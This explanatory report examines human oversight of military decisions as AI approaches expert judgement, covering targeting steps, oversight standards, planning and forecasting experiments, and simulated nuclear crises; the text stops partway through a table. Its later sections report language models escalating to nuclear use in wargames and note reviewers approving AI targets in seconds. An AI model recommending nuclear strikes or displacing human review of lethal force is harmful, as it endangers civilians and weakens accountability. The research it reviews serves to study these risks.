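# Human Oversight of Military Decisions as AI Approaches Expert Judgement

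## How military decisions are made, and who oversees them

Human oversight of military decisions means that people direct what an armed force does, check it, and answer for it afterwards. Under long-standing arrangements, orders pass down a chain of command, lawyers review attacks, investigators look into the ones that go wrong, and parliaments approve funding and ask questions. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes what these people oversee, because software now sifts satellite images, proposes targets and drafts plans, work that staff officers used to do by hand. In some tests it outperforms trained staff. A commander who approves an air strike may be approving a conclusion that no person in the headquarters reached.

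How much that matters depends on which parts of the decision the software has taken over, and a single strike contains most of them.

### One air strike, from first image to damage report

The steps an air force takes to destroy a target, such as an enemy radar station, are usually summarized as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, applies this sequence to AI targeting. A planned attack on a fixed site can take days, while an attack on a mobile target may take minutes, but the work is much the same.

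It begins with intelligence. Satellites, drones and listening posts collect far more than analysts can look at, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe how software thins it out. Vision models pick out vehicles and structures, language-processing programs read intercepted messages and social media posts, and another layer fuses the results into one picture. Their example is MetaConstellation, a platform from the US data company Palantir, whose users can set rules that trigger an alert and can put questions in plain English. (That is Palantir's own account of its product, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists tend to repeat the company's marketing unexamined.)

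The next step is target development, in which analysts establish what the site is, what it does for the enemy, who lives nearby, and whether it is on a list of protected places. If the site passes these checks, they nominate it as a target. Software can now draft the nominations. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes commanders using the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations.

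Planners then choose a weapon to destroy the radar while damaging the apartment block behind it as little as possible. They compare munitions, angles and times of day, and estimate the civilian harm from each. According to Wood and colleagues, generating, comparing and ranking courses of action (plans for carrying out a military task) is a standard function of decision software. For a single strike, a course of action is little more than a choice of aircraft, bomb and time.

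A legal adviser tests the result against the law of war. The target must be military (distinction), the expected civilian harm must not be excessive relative to the military gain (proportionality), and the attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit the harm (precautions in attack). Vendors advertise language models for writing briefings and reports, so a model could well draft the summary that the lawyer reads, which would make it harder for the lawyer to stay independent of the software. An article in The Cove proposes five questions for a legal officer to ask when a recommendation comes from AI. The first is whether the officer can distinguish the target as lawful using evidence held independently of the AI. Another is whether the model has been updated recently.

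The commander approves, changes or rejects the strike. Software has no formal role in this step, but it may have written everything on the commander's screen. In a scenario from The Cove, a commander has ninety seconds to decide on a recommendation that arrives at 2:47 a.m. from an ally's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The recommendation is based on sixteen hours of surveillance by people the commander has never met.

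After release, the weapon may partly steer itself. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, pilots chose the targets on their screens, but the drones could correct their flight after losing the radio link. The last step in the cycle is damage assessment. Analysts compare images from before and after the strike to judge whether it destroyed the radar and whether it killed anyone. Vision models can make the first pass by flagging changes in structures. This step deserves more attention than it gets, because its results feed into the intelligence for the next strike, and a false report of a clean hit becomes part of the evidence that the system works.

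Whether to destroy a particular radar is a tactical decision, because it concerns a single engagement. Operational decisions arrange many engagements into a campaign. At this level, a headquarters decides which radars to destroy in the first week, in what order, and with how much of the air force. Strategic decisions are about whether to fight at all, for what ends, and how far to escalate, and political leaders make the largest of them. Tactical judgements can be checked sooner than strategic ones. It is soon clear whether a strike has stopped a radar from transmitting, but nobody can rerun a war to see whether a different ultimatum would have prevented it. Good results from software on tactical decisions are therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle strategic ones.

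### Software that advises and weapons that choose

Nearly everything the software did in that account was advice. A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, such as targets or plans, for a person to accept, change or reject. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The radar strike would have involved an autonomous weapon only if the commander had sent a drone to patrol an area and attack whatever radars it found.

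Such weapons have existed since at least the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy could already detect and attack radar emitters, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out. More recently, Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian loitering munition deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. Still, most military AI in use today is advisory, partly because most steps in a strike consist of handling information and only one involves a weapon. Militaries had also used decision-support systems since the 1970s, and machine learning could replace the hand-written rules in them. The new software also saved a great deal of labour. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven did targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

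Autonomous weapons face more obstacles. They can act in unintended ways in surroundings where nobody has tested them, and enemies can hack them. In the United States, most also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks. A program that recommends targets doesn't need this approval, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomy excludes systems that are not weapons. Some forces also use less autonomy than their equipment allows. The Altius, a drone made by the US defence company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target.

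The boundary is nonetheless becoming harder to maintain. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Washington think tank CSIS argues that the software running from sensor to strike (the "kill chain") has itself become a weapon system and should be regulated as one. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* considers the spread of modern AI into a much wider range of operations the most urgent problem, and autonomy itself an older, more familiar worry.

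Israel's Lavender system, used in Gaza, partly supports the case for classing decision-support systems as weapons. +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that personnel approved Lavender's human targets after about twenty seconds each. The Israel Defense Forces called the figures baseless and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Lavender was decision support on either account, so that label is little help in determining who was really choosing. But classing the whole targeting chain as weapons would obscure a useful distinction, because decision support gives a person a moment to refuse. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, the principal attack planner of the 1991 Gulf air campaign, distinguished in Task & Purpose between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling" it. A system can move from supporting to controlling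 without any change to the missile.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. A human on the loop watches the system act on its own and can stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the Pentagon's categories: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised ones have a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones leave the human "out of the loop".

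A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks, so one approval can cover many explosions. Just Security's article describes a difficult case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one.

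The terms fit decision support even less well. A reviewer who approves every strike is in the loop for the strikes but has no part in earlier choices, such as which images the software sets aside or which radar it ranks above forty others.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on revised US targeting doctrine. According to a second-hand summary by the Russian outlet Life.ru, the doctrine permits a transition to systems in which AI initiates action under human observation. The doctrine cites the speed of future combat and the progress of rivals as reasons. A Pentagon official said the technology now in use does not select or engage targets on its own.

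### Who watches

Some overseers work within the chain of command. The commander can refuse a strike, the legal adviser can object to it, and an investigator can reconstruct it afterwards. They can see the classified file and act before the strike or soon after it. But they belong to the organisation that wants the strike to go ahead, and an investigator can reconstruct only what somebody recorded. The Cove article therefore calls for units to log the model, its confidence score and the checks people made for every strike that began with an AI recommendation.

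Legislatures, courts and the press oversee the military from outside. They are more independent than internal overseers but see much less of what happens. The US Congress has passed laws that require the Pentagon to disclose some information. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to its autonomy directive, report to them every year through 2029 on autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and tell Congress when it waives the directive's reviews. These duties all concern weapons, and none requires the Pentagon to report on software that recommends targets.

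Members of Congress also raise concerns by letter. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would limit the risks of hurriedly rewriting the directive in a way that cut testing or curtailed commanders' judgement. Courts become involved when somebody brings a case, as the AI company Anthropic did in 2026 in its dispute with the Pentagon. Oversight also comes from the press, which first reported most of what the public knows about Lavender.

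### Three standards for the human part

The American standard is set by the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every engagement. The Congressional Research Service reads it as calling for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and its note on the *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that the weapon can then operate autonomously. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A 2018 US government paper explained that the right level can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*,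 dated 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest available, though it is a little uncertain whether it still stands. Its wording may also become law, since the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that repeats the phrase.

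Britain's phrase is "appropriate human oversight", which appears in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's rulebook on AI (version 1.1, November 2024). The Cove article quotes it alongside the ministry's broader policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, which refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". British policy thus uses some of the same terms as the states that want a stricter rule, while letting the amount of involvement vary with the situation, much as the American directive does. "Oversight" is arguably looser than "control", because a person can oversee a system by setting its limits and monitoring its record without assessing each target. But JSP 936 covers AI in defence generally, so it also applies to the decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

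Meaningful human control, the standard favoured by many states and the Red Cross, requires people to understand and direct each use of force. More than 70 states backed a binding rule in these or similar terms at treaty talks in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). US delegates rejected the word "control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argue that no single threshold can suit every weapon and mission, and that a rigid one would hamper forces whose adversaries accept no such limit. This argument is hard to dispute for a ship under missile attack, but less persuasive when software produces thousands of targets. *Human Responsibility Retained* grants that the American model offers flexibility, but takes Gaza as a warning that "appropriate" judgement can become a nominal check. The stricter standard is also weak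 because states have not agreed on what makes control meaningful.

Although these standards differ, they put a person where that person can stop a mistake. Directive 3000.09 shows this most plainly. It requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its commander intended to break off or return to the operator for further input, on the expectation that the human will catch the machine's error. People also want a human there so that somebody answers for a killing, and that reason would hold even if the human were the worse judge. But if the software comes to judge better than the person reviewing it, that person could no longer be expected to catch its errors, and it would be unclear what the review is for.

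## How AI compares with military planners and forecasters

Whether AI judges better than the officers who review it depends a good deal on which officers and which judgements are compared. "Expert level" usually means performing a stated task at least as well as experienced professionals do under stated conditions. This definition doesn't specify whether the software must match the average professional, the best one or a whole team, and the same program can meet one of these standards but not another.

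Forecasting contests rank people and programs on one scale. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest to predict world events, a program running Anthropic's Claude finished 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a roundup of eleven analyses. It also came 33rd against the 54 people who took part most fully, which put it in the lower half of that group.

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, propose the hardest standard, that military AI should be "better than the best". For oversight, comparing the software with whoever is on duty matters more, because a better officer elsewhere in the service can't help with a strike that night.

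Forecasts can be checked against what happens, but experts have to grade a plan that nobody carries out, and experts disagree. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four credentialed military planners graded the same 190 points in briefs written by AI. They split two against two on 26 of the points. Their overall agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement about what a good plan contains limits how confidently anyone can claim that AI plans at expert level.

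### The DASH experiments

The most direct public comparison of AI with working military staff comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The staff are battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. In two-week rounds at an unclassified centre in Las Vegas, software developers, mostly from private companies, work alongside battle managers and build tools to speed up part of their job. The Air Force divides the process of making an executable plan into 13 steps, and each of the first three rounds covered one. After DASH-1, in spring 2025, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

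DASH-2, held that summer, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a given target. Major General Robert Claude said that staff wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. But some of the AI plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor, which the software proposed without allowing for cloud (The War Zone, *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*).

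The official account was more favorable. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reported that the software was as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts could be right, since the staff presumably made mistakes too, but the Air Force gave no error rate for them. The developers identified the change after seeing the errors, so the higher figure is a forecast of how the tool would perform next time.

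Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Claude's remedy for faulty plans was to keep a human in the loop to make sure all the plans were viable. If 70% were valid, a batch of 6,000 would contain 1,800 invalid ones, and an officer would need nearly 17 hours to spend ten seconds on each solution. In practice, the officer would look only at the few solutions the software ranked highest, and so would depend on its ranking.

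DASH-3 moved on to more complete plans in September 2025. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, gave the example of a bomber that can approach its target from several directions, each with different risks and requiring different support from tankers, jammers or surveillance aircraft. Six companies and one military team built tools, and the human planners came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an air strike or rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, to unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

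Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that, in results published in January 2026, people took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of those were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met the same standard.

### What the 97% measures

Those two numbers are the strongest evidence so far that software can outdo trained officers at one part of military planning, so they need close scrutiny.

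The Air Force hasn't published how many plans it graded. If the figures are simple shares of plans, it must have graded at least 21 human plans and 29 from the best tool, because smaller samples can't round to 48% and 97%. With 21 plans, the true rate for people could be roughly 28% to 68%. Even the top of that range is far below 97%, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the gap.

The grading is a bigger worry because the Air Force did it itself, and its published account does not identify the graders, define a viable plan, or reveal whether the graders knew which plans came from software. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions", a good starting point that still needed work. A plan can be viable and still need improving, so her description is consistent with the 97%, but it suggests that the bar for "viable" was not very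 high. If so, the 48% for people looks even worse, and the most likely reason for that low score is the conditions they worked in.

Ohlund described these conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took the staff outside their normal training, gave them an hour for problems that spanned air, space, sea and cyber operations, and kept them under pressure throughout. Most knew only air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. They had read about 20 pages of guidance and weapons statistics beforehand, but forgot or misremembered much of it during the experiment.

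These grounds do not justify discounting the result entirely, because tired, junior people also face unfamiliar problems with too little time in real wars. A tool that performs well in those conditions is useful because people don't. The experiment cannot show how the software compares with an experienced joint staff that has a day to work on a familiar kind of problem.

The winning tool's developers had prepared the briefing material beforehand by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form the program could use. In a war, someone would have to do this with reports that arrive late and contradict each other. The simulation also couldn't fully model weather, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. DASH-3 is therefore not evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake with clouds and infrared sensors seen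 in DASH-2.

The Air Force compared the best of the competing tools with its typical staff. Comparing the best tool with the best crew, or a middling tool with a middling crew, would have been fairer, but the published figures are not enough to make either comparison. The Air Force's approach still has some merit, because a military can copy its best program, unlike its best crew, to every headquarters. But the top tool in a single contest probably owes part of its lead to luck, and testing it again on new problems would show how much.

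Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. DASH-3 is decent evidence that a well-prepared program can beat a hurried crew at turning a briefing pack into a workable plan.

More rounds followed in 2026 but settled little. In May the Air Force joined three tools in sequence. The first recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked the means of doing it, and the third added the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team could now finish five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. The data analysis was still under way when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). According to Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the operators served as expert evaluators while the developers sat directly behind them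 and changed the tools in response. This arrangement helps developers improve the software, but it is a poor way to evaluate it.

In another DASH round in July, the organisers measured each trial with and without the new tools. Henley's official write-up, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no accuracy figures, and the Air Force appears to have published no viability rates since DASH-3. Ohlund now wants to give crews ambiguous problems that have "no perfect answer". Those would be closer to what commanders face, but it would be much harder to measure what share of the answers was right.

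### Working out what the problem is

In DASH, somebody else had already framed the problem. In a real headquarters the staff do that themselves, in a step called mission analysis. They read the orders and intelligence and work out what the task is, what limits apply, what they are assuming, and what the commander still needs to find out. They draft courses of action only after this, so a mistake in mission analysis carries through to everything that follows.

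In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI and at Data Machines published MA-Bench, a test of this step. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises involving real countries, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents, and listed 1,257 things that a good brief should contain or avoid. The researchers then gave the packets to twenty AI models. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right.

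The models did worse the more they had to work out for themselves. They included 58% of the points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those they had to assemble from several documents, and 33% of those they had to infer. For example, in one scenario the United States is protecting Cuban civilians while its planners have also been ordered to prepare for possible regime change. A competent staff should notice that each mission undermines the other and that the two must stay separate, even though this would not appear on a checklist of orders. Models were good at listing constraints (72%) but bad at identifying the information a commander would need before deciding (31%).

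About 60% of the failures were omissions. The typical brief was fluent and contained few sentences that a reader could mark as false, but it failed to connect facts that were already on the page. It also made three to five of the specific mistakes that the experts had warned against, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Letting models reason for longer made no consistent difference. One model, Claude Fable 5.1, failed in another way because its provider's content filter cut off every brief it wrote in one crisis and four out of five in another.

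MA-Bench shows where AI planning is weak, but the 62% score doesn't establish whether AI plans better or worse than a human staff. A human planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief, so the researchers collected none, and nobody knows what officers would score. The 48% in DASH-3 is a reason not to assume they would score high. The models also had to keep to 3,000 words, and their scores rose when the researchers removed that limit. An AI model graded the briefs, although it agreed with the four human planners about as well as they agreed with each other.

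Staff colleges have also used generative AI in their wargames, though the evidence from these is more anecdotal. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI product then running OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one, a team planning for the Pacific theatre asked Donovan for a solution and built on its answer, which ignored the limits on their resources. They discovered the flaw half an hour into play, but one member still objected that "the machine said it was okay". They nearly lost the game because of the delay.

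In the other exercise, student strategists drafted a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack, and neither they nor the software mentioned Taiwan. The lead instructor noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI is incapable, by design, of abductive reasoning, which they define as drawing inferences about a situation with no precedent. One omission is weak evidence for such a broad claim, particularly when the students missed the same thing, and Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o is also far behind the models of late 2026, so the exercises are more useful as a warning about how teams treat a machine's first answer than as a measure of what AI can do.

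### Forecasting

A commander planning to attack an enemy radar has to predict whether it will still be there in an hour, how the enemy will react to losing it, and whether an ally will object. Nobody seems to have published a large contest between AI and officers on such questions, but several contests have compared AI with people who are exceptionally good at predicting public events.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs one in which a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as the ten best AI programs, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means a draw and a negative number means that the professionals were ahead:

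| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer 2026 result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The teams may still differ, because scores vary so much between questions that the comparison could miss a modest lead for either one. The gap has shrunk sharply since mid-2025, and that change is harder to explain by chance.

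Results again differed between teams and individuals. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Bots did better as a team only when someone chose the team well, and all 274 together scored 12 points worse than the professionals.

Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 its organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events, which a program can't predict simply by extending a trend. The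 human side of the comparison is weaker because the organisers last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and have extrapolated from them since.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the answer, disputed the finding. In *Not So Fast*, it argued that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, while its own forecasters held steady before a US central bank decision and were right. It also said Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten the bots by a large margin in every contest. That fits the results from 2024 and early 2025, but not those from the two seasons in 2026.

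Some sceptics have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalled writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, partly because they didn't seem able to produce new insights. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, dropped that view once the models began solving important open problems in mathematics. On 20 August a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and AI systems held the top two places when it ended in September, as AFP reported in October 2026.

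How much of this carries over to war is uncertain. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, typical questions in the Metaculus contest were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Such questions have clear answers within months, and the news coverage that helps to answer them is mostly honest. In war, an enemy general hides real preparations and fakes others. Commanders also need conditional forecasts, such as what the enemy will do if they bomb a bridge and what it will do if they don't, and only one of the two can be checked. Still, the results are evidence that AI can predict political events as well as skilled people can.

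### Whether military judgement can be automated

Some scholars think that even a perfect record in such contests would leave the case for human command intact, or strengthen it. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) takes its argument from economics. When a product becomes cheaper, the things used with it become more valuable, as cheap printers raise the demand for ink. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which by this argument makes the other parts of a decision more valuable. According to Georgia Tech's summary, these are data about the situation, judgement about which action best serves one's goals and values, and the action itself.

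For the radar strike, a prediction might be that a certain bomb has a 90% chance of destroying the radar and will probably kill two people in the block behind it. Somebody then has to judge whether destroying the radar is worth the likely deaths. Better software improves the estimates, and as the number of estimates grows, people have to make such judgements more often.

Goldfarb and Lindsay add that war is short of the good data and clear aims that made AI succeed in business. Enemies will also attack both, by corrupting the data or by confusing and dividing the people who decide. They therefore expect AI to bring more uncertainty, friction and controversy, and they reject the idea of fast robotic wars. The subtitle of their earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), describes human judgement as both an organisational strength and a "strategic liability".

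Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, goes further and doubts the predictions themselves. The OODA loop is the US Air Force strategist John Boyd's model of a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Johnson thinks the most important part is orientation, in which people use their experience, culture and habits of mind to make sense of what they observe, and that militaries miss this when they cite the loop, as they usually do, as a reason to be fast. Machine learning finds patterns in past cases, but Johnson argues that war is non-linear, meaning small causes can have huge effects, and that an opponent who reacts makes each war different from the last. He therefore expects software trained on the past to fail when it matters most, and tactical errors to spread upwards into strategy. He concludes that AI can't reliably complement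 human commanders in reading a strategic situation, let alone replace them.

Hill and Gerras reply, in the Army War College's journal *War Room*, that this argument confuses what people want with what is possible. They suspect that many people who make confident statements about human judgement say "we cannot do it" when they mean "we should not do it". People tire, forget and get emotional. Human minds span a narrow range of ability, and nothing suggests that the top of that range is the limit of what is possible. Hill and Gerras would therefore test AI against human experts in simulated battles full of uncertainty, rather than argue from principle.

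This is a good answer to Johnson, who treats human flexibility as a fixed advantage, but people's biological limits don't show that software will do better in war. The proposed test is also limited, because designers can put only the surprises they have thought of into a simulated battle, and Johnson is worried about the ones they haven't. Hill and Gerras also demand far more evidence against AI's superiority than for it. They call it inevitable, yet would accept that AI can't beat the best humans only after, probably, decades of failure and hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. Even if they are right about the long run, an army choosing what to field next year needs to know how good the software is now.

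The forecasting results are strong evidence against a permanent human lead in prediction. DASH-3 is weaker evidence against the idea that people always cope better with unfamiliar problems. In that experiment, new problems overwhelmed the staff, while the best tool kept track of the whole briefing. But the briefing contained the facts the tool needed, which would not be available in a real surprise. MA-Bench gives Johnson some support, because models did worst when they had to work out what a situation implied. That support may not last, because a low score in 2026 doesn't establish a fixed limit, and the bots' record at Metaculus shows how quickly such a gap can close.

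None of these tests can assess Goldfarb and Lindsay's central claim, which is about who should choose the aims. In DASH, the planners and the software received the commander's intent in the same briefing pack, and the graders judged whether a plan was workable, not whether the aim was worth pursuing. In the War College exercise on the Chinese cyber-attack, the students settled on a far less aggressive policy than the software first recommended. Which policy was better depends on how much risk of war with China one would accept to punish a cyber-attack, which a record of accurate predictions cannot determine.

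## Crisis and nuclear decisions

Decisions about how much risk of war to accept matter most in a confrontation between nuclear powers, where there is also the least evidence for judging them. In October 1962, after the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba, several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade instead, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. Nobody knows whether an air strike would have gone worse, although Kennedy's choice is usually considered a triumph of judgement.

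Such crises are also too rare for luck to average out, so the absence of nuclear war does not rule out fairly reckless leadership. Suppose there have been ten of comparable gravity since 1945. If leaders had run a 26% risk of nuclear war in each, they would still have had about a one in twenty chance of avoiding it in all ten.

AI has no track record in nuclear crises, and Johnson, the critic of automated command, points out in an essay for CSIS that software would have to learn nuclear brinkmanship from synthetic simulations because real data are lacking. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the behaviour of language models with that of governments in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. This can show whether a model acts like past leaders, but those leaders may have been wrong. Experts disagree starkly about the right decisions, so *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*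 (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) marks no answer right or wrong.

### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody can score these decisions, so researchers have mostly recorded what models do in invented crises. The results are often alarming, but it is less clear whether they reflect the models' judgement, their imitation of texts about war, or the instructions in the prompt.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulations where one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each model played three scenarios, ten times each. Every day, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, even when no nation had attacked another, and none had significantly de-escalated by the end. A raw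 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, chose nuclear strikes about 7% of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear strikes were otherwise rare. They made up 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in the peaceful scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched any.

Rivera and colleagues suspect the models were imitating their training text, since scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they wind down. The raw GPT-4's behaviour fits this idea, because it had only learned to continue text, though it also received less information about earlier turns than the other models. The prompts probably contributed too, since they described some nations as wanting to overturn the world order. These models are now obsolete, but Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer ones in 2025,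 according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares national security experts with language models playing the same game. In 48 teams, 214 experts advised a US president during a crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each instructed to simulate a team of people, played 80 games per set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The weakest model thus resembled the experts most, which is a good reason not to treat resemblance to experts as skill.

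The simulated players also imitated human players only superficially. Their discussions showed "farcical harmony", and describing them all as pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what they did. The experiment could not show that the experts chose better, because Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best action.

The most dramatic results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers against each other. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in all. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

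In 95% of the games at least one side crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulated accidents pushed GPT-5.2's choice up to that level. No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. (The 95% may be slightly too high. Payne set the threshold at 450 points on a ladder where two mere threats score 850 and 950, so a few games may have crossed it through threats alone.)

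The rules of Payne's game explain much of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Threats to destroy cities counted for little until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one. The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and in another that backing down would lose them their allies. A person who wanted to win this game would probably escalate too.

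Payne replies that models with the same prompts behaved very differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. This shows that the models have tendencies of their own, but it doesn't make the 95% figure a good estimate of what a model would advise in a real crisis.

Two studies from August 2026 show the influence of the prompt more clearly. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models for the last move in a board game in which a nuclear strike would guarantee victory and the enemy could not retaliate. Each model played 30 times in each of three situations and four languages. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the rest of the prompt in English, telling the model to reason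 in English raised the launch rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese gave 37%. The prompt never mentioned civilians or morality, but the model often brought up the moral consequences of a strike when it reasoned in Japanese. This looks like an effect of what people have written about nuclear weapons in each language, whereas a considered view about destroying a country should not depend on the language one thinks in.

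Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers. The models chose to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, but the models' inconsistency is harder to defend. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of the escalation questions a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

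GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, so their results for it can be put side by side:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's situation | How often it crossed the line to nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Final move, with certain victory and no retaliation | 93–100% of runs |
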